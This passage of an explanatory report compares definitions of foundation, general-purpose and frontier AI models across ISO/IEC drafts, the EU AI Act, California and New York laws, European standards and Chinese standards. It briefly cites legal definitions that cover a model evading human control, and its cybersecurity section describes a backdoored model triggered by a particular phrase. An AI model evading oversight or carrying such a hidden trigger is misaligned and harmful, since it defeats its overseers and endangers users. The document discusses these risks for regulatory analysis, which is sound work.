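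Both projects began in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. DIN's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025) gives 27 October as the companion's starting date. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee, meeting in Seoul in April 2024, gave each project 36 months and set 26 October 2026 as the target for publication. This implies that the vocabulary project also began in October 2023. The committee also supported a request to make the vocabulary amendment free, so the clauses now for sale may become public when ISO publishes the final text.

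Drafting initially went faster than planned. The committee had expected to reach the committee stage in October 2025, but by then both drafts were already at the later enquiry stage, with voting open from 25 August to 17 November. The forecast slipped after the vote. In spring 2026, the European catalogue entries for the two drafts, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) and ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), listed the enquiry as closed and 17 March 2027 as the publication date, nearly five months after SC 42's own target. The entries do not include the result of the vote or the comments that came with it.

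In its August 2026 update on standards in progress, ISO (2026) listed neither amendment among the documents registered as committee drafts, sent out for a vote or published during July. A final vote or publication in August or September remains possible, but the public record does not show one. No revised wording is public, so the 2025 definitions are the latest available, though SC 42 could have changed them since in response to national comments.

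### Amendment 2

SC 42 registered a second amendment to the vocabulary on 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting on the generative AI amendment closed. The new amendment's subject is not public. ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, has no subtitle or scope, and neither does DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, the German project that began in December.

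The missing subtitle means little, because the first amendment had none in the Seoul resolutions of 2024 and was subtitled "Generative AI" only later. The pairing of the two standards, which SC 42 has repeated, is a slightly better clue. According to ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)*, SC 42 registered a second amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 the next day, which suggests a subject connected with machine learning. That could be categories for more capable models, but it could also be many other things.

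Both second amendments were only at the preparatory stage, so a proposal for new terms could still get in fairly easily. If SC 42 allows 36 months again, publication would be due around October 2028.

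## How do laws define general-purpose and frontier models?

SC 42 could leave numbers out of its definition of a foundation model because a vocabulary imposes no duties. Legislators in the EU, California and New York had to decide which developers would have duties, and all of them used a figure for training compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers do to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The laws write the figures as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is a hundred times 10²³ FLOP.

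### The AI Act's definitions

Four definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act build on one another, beginning with the general-purpose AI model in point 63. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote this definition in full. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks no matter how its developer puts it on the market, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision only as an example, much as the note to the ISO/IEC draft does. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

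The Act's word "competently" sets a minimum level of performance, but the ISO/IEC draft has no such minimum. The Act also has no equivalent of the draft's "readily adapted", so BERT, which is useful mostly after fine-tuning, is clearly a foundation model under the draft but may not be a general-purpose model under the Act.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (online edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu). This is close to the everyday meaning of "frontier". The Commission takes the definition to include any model that is among the most advanced, though read literally it might cover only the leading model and its equals. The Commission also expects the required level to rise over time, so an unchanged model could stop having high-impact capabilities in the legal sense.

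Under point 65, a systemic risk is specific to those capabilities and can spread at scale through the firms that build on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it affects areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. If a simple program can sort job applications as unfairly as an advanced one, that unfairness is not a systemic risk. This definition comes closer than any other in the Act to capability-dependent risk.

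Point 66 defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else. ChatGPT fits this definition, but a program that sorts job applications does not, even if it runs on the same language model. Unlike the 2022 vocabulary, the Act classifies the underlying model separately, and the model's developer keeps the duties that come with that classification.

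### The class for models with systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class called "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission is to specify the tools in later legislation. Meanwhile, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold still stands in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. Legislators meant it as a starting point, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve and for adding benchmarks.

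Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when the Commission itself designates a model as having systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. Later criteria cover what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it has access to, and the types of input and output it handles, such as biological sequences. The last criteria concern its reach, which the Annex presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has a good deal of discretion.

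A developer whose model meets the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, they may have to give notice before training starts. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not match the most advanced ones, for example by submitting benchmark results, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model with high-impact capabilities safe enough to leave the class. It interprets safeguards as a way of fulfilling the duties, with no effect on whether the duties apply.

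### The 10²³ criterion

The definition in point 63 includes no test that developers can apply to a model. The Commission decided that listing the required capabilities was not feasible, and its July 2025 guidelines give an "indicative criterion" instead. Under this criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

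The compute figure is based on a passage in the Act's introduction, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. For large language models that use the common transformer design, the Commission estimates compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training. By this formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

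Counting parameters and counting operations can give opposite results. Among the eight unnamed models that the Commission used as a guide, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters passes the billion-parameter test but fails the compute test, because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another, with 600 million parameters, passes only the compute test, because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

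The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10²² in its consultation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that it raised the figure because the smaller models among its original examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That is a judgement about who should have duties, since being trained at a university does not make a model less general. At least 201 models exceed the higher threshold and another 126 might, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

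The Commission bases its choice of output types on the view that models which generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It includes image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of picture. The same argument could be made for music, but the Commission treats music differently. One of the guidelines' examples is a song generator trained with 10²⁴ operations. It meets the criterion because sung lyrics count as speech, but the Commission still excludes it if music is all it can competently do. It is hard to see why composing anything on request is a narrow range of tasks if drawing anything on request is a wide one.

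The criterion is only a first test, as the song generator shows. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if it can do only a few tasks, and in exceptional cases a model that does not meet it can qualify. The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What counts as training

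The EU counts computation differently for its two thresholds. For the threshold of 10²³ operations, a developer adds up the operations that directly contributed to adjusting the model's parameters. For the threshold of 10²⁵, the developer counts nearly all the computation that improved the model before release, including generating private synthetic data. If an existing model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation used to write all 100 counts. The developer leaves out tests and failed experiments. The EU allows the estimate to be off by up to 30 percent.

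A developer that trains one model to imitate another, a process called distillation, need not count the compute that went into the model being imitated. A small model could therefore gain much of the ability of a far larger one and stay below 10²⁵, in which case the Commission would have to use its power to designate it.

### American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first American definition with a compute figure. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. The definition covered models even if their developers had added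 safeguards. Until the government set technical conditions, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

State laws have since kept the 10²⁶ figure and dropped dangerous ability from the definition. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The first two conditions concern how the developer made the model, and the ISO/IEC draft requires neither. A developer who set out to build a specialised model but ended up with a versatile one could argue that SB 53's definition does not cover it.

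California's SB 53 blurs the distinction between models and systems. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is almost the same wording as the EU's definition of an AI *system* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. Read on its own, SB 53's definition could cover a whole chatbot, but the rest of the law deals with training runs and model weights, so "model" clearly means the trained component.

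California law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other significant changes. The law separately defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law thus uses compute to identify frontier models and requires the largest companies to assess how dangerous theirs are.

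The law also defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must then also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from models it uses internally.

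New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally required a frontier model to have used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the resulting amendment was introduced in January 2026 and passed the second chamber in March (Pozza, Scott and White). The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

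A start-up that spent $150 million on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned $20 million in a year would have been a large developer under the first version of New York's law, but is a frontier developer with lighter duties under the amended version. Firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

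New York's amended definition of a frontier model, which IRMI sets out, uses the 10²⁶ figure and counts compute much as California does. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Other states are also legislating, including Illinois with SB 315.

### Four models under three definitions

Four hypothetical models show where the ISO/IEC draft and the laws differ. The first is a small neural network that a bank uses to flag suspicious card payments. The second is a protein model that biologists adapt to many kinds of prediction, trained with 5 × 10²³ operations. That size is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey of models above 10²³ operations, includes some for protein sequences. The other two are language models, one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations (for example, with 50 billion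 parameters and 10 trillion training tokens) and one with 2 × 10²⁶. All four are on the market in the EU and California.

| Model | Draft ISO/IEC entry | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | AI model, but not a foundation model | Not a general-purpose model | Neither a foundation model nor a frontier model |
| Protein model, 5 × 10²³ | Foundation model | Probably not a general-purpose model | Perhaps a foundation model, but not a frontier model |
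| Language model, 3 × 10²⁴ | Foundation model | General-purpose model, without systemic risk unless the Commission designates it | Foundation model, but not a frontier model |
| Language model, 2 × 10²⁶ | Foundation model | General-purpose model, presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |

All three texts exclude the fraud classifier, regardless of how much compute is used to train it. The Commission excludes a chess program trained with 10²⁴ operations if it can only play chess, and California applies its 10²⁶ threshold only to foundation models.

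The definitions disagree most about the protein model. It is a foundation model under the ISO/IEC draft, where one domain is enough. It has five times the compute in the Commission's criterion but does not meet that criterion, because it does not generate language, images or video. The guidelines treat a weather model the same way. Although a protein sequence is a string of letters, it probably does not count as text, because the Commission's reasons for including language concern communicating and reasoning, which such strings do not allow.

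The protein model could still qualify as an exception if its tasks were varied enough, and the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII suggests that legislators did not think such models were excluded. But under Article 51, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. If the protein model is not one, it cannot be designated, however useful it might be to someone designing a toxin. Its training compute is also 200 times below California's threshold, and it is unclear whether protein data alone would count as "broad". The 2023 executive order is the only one of these texts under which the model's training compute would have mattered, because that compute exceeds the order's separate threshold for biological data.

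The smaller language model is a foundation model under both the ISO/IEC draft and California law, and a general-purpose model in the EU. These labels roughly agree, but their consequences differ. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the developer's duties: keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply if the developer releases the model under a suitable open-source licence. California imposes no duties on developers merely because their model is a foundation model.

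The larger language model was trained with twenty times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and twice California's threshold. The ISO/IEC draft puts it in the same class as the smaller language model and the protein model, because the draft's only measure is the range of tasks. In the EU, the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. California has no such procedure because compute is part of its definition, so a model above the threshold is a frontier model even if it performs poorly. The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but California would not class it as a frontier model.

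### Facts outside the model

To apply the ISO/IEC entry, an assessor needs to know what people can do with a model and, on one reading, whether it is in use. The laws define classes of models that trigger legal duties, and whether a model belongs to a class depends partly on facts about the developer, the market or other models. If the company behind the larger language model grew from $450 million to $550 million in revenue, its duties in California would increase the next year even if the model stayed the same. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a compute threshold as a regulatory trigger that identifies models that may warrant closer scrutiny. Because the duties must fall on someone, each law also defines a developer or provider.

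If a small firm fine-tunes the larger language model using 10²⁴ operations of its own, the result is a foundation model under the ISO/IEC draft, regardless of who made it. In California, the firm is not a frontier developer, because it has not used enough compute itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm takes on a provider's duties only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute, and 10²⁴ operations is far below that.

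Laws also have to specify when duties start. The Commission treats a general-purpose model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model with the intention of passing 10²⁶ operations. Both rules cover partly trained models, which may not yet be "AI models" under the strict reading of the ISO/IEC draft. Models that are never released are a harder case. California requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use. The EU's duties depend on putting the model on the market, but the Commission interprets this to include internal use that is essential for providing a service to others or that affects people's rights in the EU.

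Vague wording in a vocabulary standard can cause disagreement, but in a law it can also lead to fines. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, which is a good reason to give them a numerical threshold they can check in advance. Such thresholds go out of date, so the EU and California laws both provide for revision. The Commission must amend the EU thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 and every year after that whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must take into account similar thresholds in international standards, but the public part of SC 42's draft contains none.

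## Do the European standards written for the AI Act cover general-purpose models?

No, the European Commission has asked only for standards on high-risk AI systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European committee JTC 21 is writing them for the organisations that provide such systems. The AI Act also allows for standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission has put off asking for any.

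### Two requests with the same list

The European Commission first requested standards for the Act on 22 May 2023, in M/593. The Act was still a proposal, and the European Parliament's vote for duties on foundation models was three weeks away. The second request, M/613, followed on 23 June 2025, when the Act had been in force for nearly eleven months and included a chapter on general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals and replaces M/593. The Commission updated the detailed requirements to match the final law but stated that the scope of the standards should stay the same.

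The Commission's request lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking a system against the law. Every item refers to "AI systems", and the term "general-purpose" does not appear in the request. The Commission also told the drafters to pay particular attention to Chapters I, IV and IX of the Act, while the rules on general-purpose models are in Chapter V.

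Much of the request depends on intended use. It requires the standards to reduce risks that arise from how providers design and develop high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose", and it defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform "the task for which it has been designed". This definition suits a program that sorts job applications, but drafters could not use it to state how accurate the language model inside that program is, because the model was not designed for a particular task.

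M/613 gave CEN and CENELEC only ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, to deliver all ten items. The first draft did not reach public enquiry until that autumn. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which covers JTC 21's work.

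### What Article 40 allows

Article 40 of the Act is wider than either request because it extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose AI models that comply with harmonised standards (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Those standards could cover the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model and the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The introduction to M/613 summarises Article 40 but mentions only the rule for high-risk systems.

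It is less clear whether the Commission has to request standards for general-purpose models. Article 40 requires it to issue requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on providers of these models. A strict reader could argue that a request became due when those duties began to apply in August 2025. On a looser reading, "as applicable" lets the Commission judge whether a request is needed yet. The Commission has acted on the looser reading, which the wording seems to allow.

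The Commission has less discretion on energy, because Article 40 also requires the request to ask for documents on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, without the qualifier "as applicable". None of the ten items in M/613 is about energy. JTC 21 has a project on the environmental impact of AI, but its title refers to "artificial intelligence systems and services".

### Whose definitions apply

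M/613 also requires all the standards to use a common set of terms, which should come from international standards as far as the Act permits. No standard may contradict a definition in the Act. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the standard must note the difference in its foreword and in an annex that matches its clauses to legal requirements, and the Act's definition prevails. If the Act does not define a term, the standard's definition must still respect what the legislators intended.

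Under these rules, JTC 21 could probably adopt SC 42's definition of a foundation model, since the Act does not define that term. But it could not use "foundation model" as another name for a general-purpose AI model, because the two definitions cover different sets of models.

SC 42 is still changing the international terms. ETUC reported in December 2025 that national bodies had approved the generative AI amendment "with comments", so the vocabulary will probably gain a definition of a foundation model. According to ETUC's November newsletter, SC 42 planned at its meeting in Sydney from 20 to 24 October 2025 to amend the vocabulary and ISO/IEC 23053 again, adding terms for agentic AI, which is AI that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. The ISO and DIN project records do not give the subject of this second pair of amendments. An entry for agentic AI would describe how a system behaves and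 would not necessarily separate the most capable models from the rest.

### EN 18286, the quality management standard

In 2026, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to make sure that its products meet their requirements. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as being for "organizations that provide AI systems" in any sector.

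Greece's standards body posted online the full October 2025 enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). CEN and CENELEC may have changed some wording before publication, but the scope they announced for the final standard is almost identical to the draft's.

The draft's clause "Terms relating to the AI Act" has nine entries, eight of them taken from the Act with small changes. The draft never defines "general-purpose AI model", so readers have to look it up in the Act. The phrase appears only in the entry for "provider", which, like the Act, covers anyone who develops "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" and puts it on the market under their own name.

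The draft's definition of "provider" covers a company that only publishes a model's weights, but its scope clause is limited to organisations that provide AI systems. The requirements are also written for systems. The provider must determine "the intended purpose of the AI system" at the start, derive requirements from it, and test the system for that purpose and for foreseeable misuse. A model developer that also sells a chatbot could apply all this to the chatbot, but that would give it no presumption of conformity for its duties on the model. The annex that matches the draft to the law lists only parts of Articles 11, 17 and 72, all of which concern high-risk systems.

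JTC 21 copied five of the draft's entries from the 2022 vocabulary: inference, machine learning algorithm, machine learning model, prediction and training. It took the definition of "AI system" from the Act instead. The draft keeps the vocabulary's definition of a prediction as the primary output of an AI system, but uses "AI system" in the Act's sense. Because JTC 21 copied the text and cited the 2022 edition, the generative AI amendment will not change these entries.

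### The other JTC 21 texts

Six more drafts cover most of the remaining list. For these, the column on general-purpose AI is based only on the public parts, which are the scopes and some opening pages.

| Text | Subject | What it covers | Mention of general-purpose AI | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Organisations that provide AI systems | In the definition of "provider" (October 2025 draft) | Published |
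| prEN 18228 | Risk management | AI systems and the organisations that provide them | None | Public enquiry in Germany until 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | AI systems | None | Enquiry draft, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | AI systems | None | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | High-risk AI systems | None, but it mentions "pre-trained components" | Enquiry in Lithuania from May to July 2026 |
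| prEN 18283 | Bias | AI systems | None | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Datasets | None | Working draft expected by early 2026 |

The risk management draft matters most for capability-dependent risk. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the German project record. Two companies could therefore follow it and reach different conclusions about the same danger. The quality management draft uses this text's definition of risk management, which covers "the entire life cycle" of an AI system. Read literally, that definition excludes a developer's work on a model before anyone has planned a system.

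JTC 21 had trouble finishing this text. In December 2025 its working group was finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft and was still clarifying which organisations the standard covers. To save time, it had set aside contributions on particular risks and planned to use them in a separate risk catalogue from 2026. That catalogue could include risks from an underlying model, but its contents are not yet public. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany opened its enquiry on 11 September, so the text can still change.

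Both parts of the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, are primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists a clause called "Terms related to the EU AI Act", nearly the same heading as in the quality management draft. If JTC 21 wrote both clauses the same way, this one may well contain the same entry for "provider" and the same undefined phrase. It could also define a general-purpose AI model, but the definition would have to follow the Act.

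CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), comes closest to addressing the model inside a system. It covers attacks that tamper with training data or with "pre-trained components used in training", a phrase from Article 15 of the Act. A general-purpose model that a firm fine-tunes for its own product would be such a component. An attacker might, for example, publish a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. The draft also covers inputs designed to make a model produce errors and attacks that extract confidential data. These are all attacks on the AI system itself. The scope does not mention people using the system to attack other computers, so a system could meet the standard and still contain a model that is very good at finding security flaws.

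The drafts on bias and data quality were at an earlier stage. The bias draft covers how to assess and treat bias in AI systems, including bias that is "unwanted" under the specifications of the provider and deployer. The data draft sets out how to design, collect and prepare datasets and how to measure whether they are complete, correct, relevant and representative. The data requirements suit a hospital that trains a program on its own X-rays, but a firm that buys access to a language model never sees most of the training data, so it could apply them only to the data it adds or tests with.

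SC 42 leads, and JTC 21 follows, two texts on language tasks. ISO/IEC 23281 gives an overview of these tasks and the competing names for them. It might eventually make tasks easier to count, a difficulty that makes "a wide range" so vague. ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to measure the quality of a language system's results. An assessor could use it to check how well a chatbot translates, but good translation reveals little about what else the model can do. SC 42 and JTC 21 are also working together on ISO/IEC 42102, a taxonomy of the "methods and capabilities" of AI systems. According to its description, the taxonomy will provide a common way of describing capabilities. The description does not mention levels or thresholds.

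JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to all these standards, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. It will explain their key terms, but it is for providers of high-risk systems and will contain no requirements.

### Why the Commission has not asked for model standards

The Commission first wants to see how well the existing Code of Practice works, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. In its answers to common questions, the Commission describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, but notes that the current standards focus on high-risk systems and that only standards give a presumption of conformity. By early October 2026, there was no public sign of a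 request for model standards.

It was already clear before M/613 that such standards would be hard to write. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) divided the problem of AI standards into risk assessment, risk mitigation and the particular challenges of general-purpose systems such as GPT-4. They warned that AI standards were still immature compared with those in similar industries.

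CEN and CENELEC then made it harder for JTC 21 to start work on general-purpose models on its own initiative. A committee can normally propose a standard without waiting for the Commission, but on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board, which oversees their whole programme, postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the public enquiry on the requested standards is over, and a working group must then deal with the comments before starting anything new. Since the request covers only high-risk systems, a proposal on general-purpose models would almost certainly have to wait. The Board acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met market needs.

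To speed up the work, a second decision, of 14 to 16 October, asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. It also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without the usual final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. ETUC reported that some JTC 21 experts objected. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures, calls them exceptional and temporary, and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target. If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they will leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a country that asked for a definition of a general-purpose model during the enquiry could have to wait for a revision.

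The target looks hard to meet, because the German enquiry on risk management ends in the middle of that quarter and a catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity draft.

The missing standards delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were ready. The law that followed postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). On 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU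 AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some asked about safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of standard-setting that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that it would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies. That might one day offer another route to a text on general-purpose models, but the Parliament and the member states have yet to consider the proposal.

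### A division of labour, or a gap?

The Commission probably separated models from systems on purpose. Few companies train large general-purpose models, and the AI Office supervises them directly, with the power to demand documents and test models itself. National authorities across the EU will supervise most high-risk systems, which come from many more providers, so a common written standard is more useful there. A code is also quicker to produce, which matters because a standard fixed in 2023 would have described only the models that existed then. The first standard for the Act took about three years from the original request, while independent experts drafted the Code in less than a year.

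The Code seems to be temporary under the Act, however. Article 53 lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". The legislators evidently expected a standard at some point, and the Commission's decision to test the Code first is consistent with that as long as the testing eventually ends.

The other reading starts with the companies that build on these models. Suppose a firm sells a program that sorts job applications and runs on another company's language model. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so EN 18286 applies to it. The draft's clause on supply chains requires the firm to have procedures to ensure that outside components meet its requirements and the law. The firm must also set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance, and keep what they supply "within the control of its quality management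 system".

This works for a firm that buys cameras or cleaned data, but it is harder with a language model from one of the largest technology companies, which is unlikely to negotiate its procedures with a small customer. The draft also suggests telling suppliers about any checks the firm plans to carry out "at the external suppliers' premises", which for a language model would be a data centre. The clause gives software and hardware as examples of components, and there is no separate guidance on models.

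If the developer replaces the model with a more capable version, the firm must also review the consequences for its own system. The draft recommends recording which model version each system uses, which would help. But the firm's review starts from the intended purpose of sorting applications, along with foreseeable misuse. No JTC 21 text published so far explains how to identify the new model's added abilities, or what evidence the firm should request from the developer. The Act does require the developer to give the firm some documentation. If the developer has signed the Code, that may reassure the firm, but it gives the firm's own system no presumption of conformity.

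The division of labour explains why CEN and CENELEC have no standard for model developers, but it explains less well why their standards for system providers cover the models those providers buy so thinly. JTC 21 could have written a clause on testing a supplied general-purpose model without a new request, since risk management and quality management were both on the Commission's list. It probably left this out because, under great time pressure, it followed the pattern of European product law, from which the Act's rules for high-risk systems come. Under that law, a manufacturer knows what its product is for and chooses the parts to suit.

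ETSI, the third European standards body, took a different approach in January 2026 with EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models as well as systems, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). Its 13 principles cover the life cycle from design to end of life, and it applies to AI based on deep neural networks, including generative AI. The standard therefore covers models without defining a general-purpose one. Its scope doesn't single out the most capable models, since a small spam filter can be a deep neural network too. The Commission addressed M/613 only to CEN and CENELEC, so ETSI's standard is not one of the requested texts. However, JTC 21 has to take ETSI's work into account, especially on cybersecurity.

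M/613 allows CEN and CENELEC to tell the Commission if they think its scope should change. It expires on 28 February 2027, less than four months after the German enquiry on risk management closes.

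## What do Chinese, American and other standards bodies define?

China already has national standards for large AI models, while the European Commission has put off requesting similar ones. The Chinese standards mainly use the term "large-scale model" (大模型, literally "big model"), and the only figure they attach to it is a number of parameters. In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, uses a category based on potential for harm. Japan, Canada and South Korea have adopted the ISO/IEC vocabulary as their own.

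### China's AI vocabulary

China issued its own AI vocabulary, GB/T 41867, in October 2022, three months after the ISO/IEC one, and it took effect on 1 May 2023. "GB" stands for national standard and "T" for recommended, so companies need not follow it. It sorts its terms into four groups: basic terms, general techniques, techniques for particular fields, and safety and ethics. The first few entries include hardware, such as AI servers and server clusters. The drafters came from universities and from companies such as Huawei, Baidu and IBM's Chinese subsidiary.

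Some entries in the Chinese vocabulary closely match the ISO/IEC text. CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary that a Tsinghua University centre compiled for its work on AI and international security, reproduces several of them. Like the 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary, the Chinese one defines machine learning as a process of optimizing a model's parameters by computation so that its behaviour reflects data or experience. Both also note that most work on neural networks no longer follows the biological neurons that inspired them. According to CISS, the China Electronics Standardization Institute had already taken a model of the AI system life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989 for a white paper in 2021, a year before the international standard came out.

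The 2022 Chinese vocabulary probably has no entry for "large-scale model". A July 2025 standard from the Internet Society of China, an industry association, cites the vocabulary for its entry on reinforcement learning but cites a newer standard, GB/T 45288.1, for its entry on "large-scale model". GB/T 45288.1 cites no earlier source for the definition.

### What makes a model "large"

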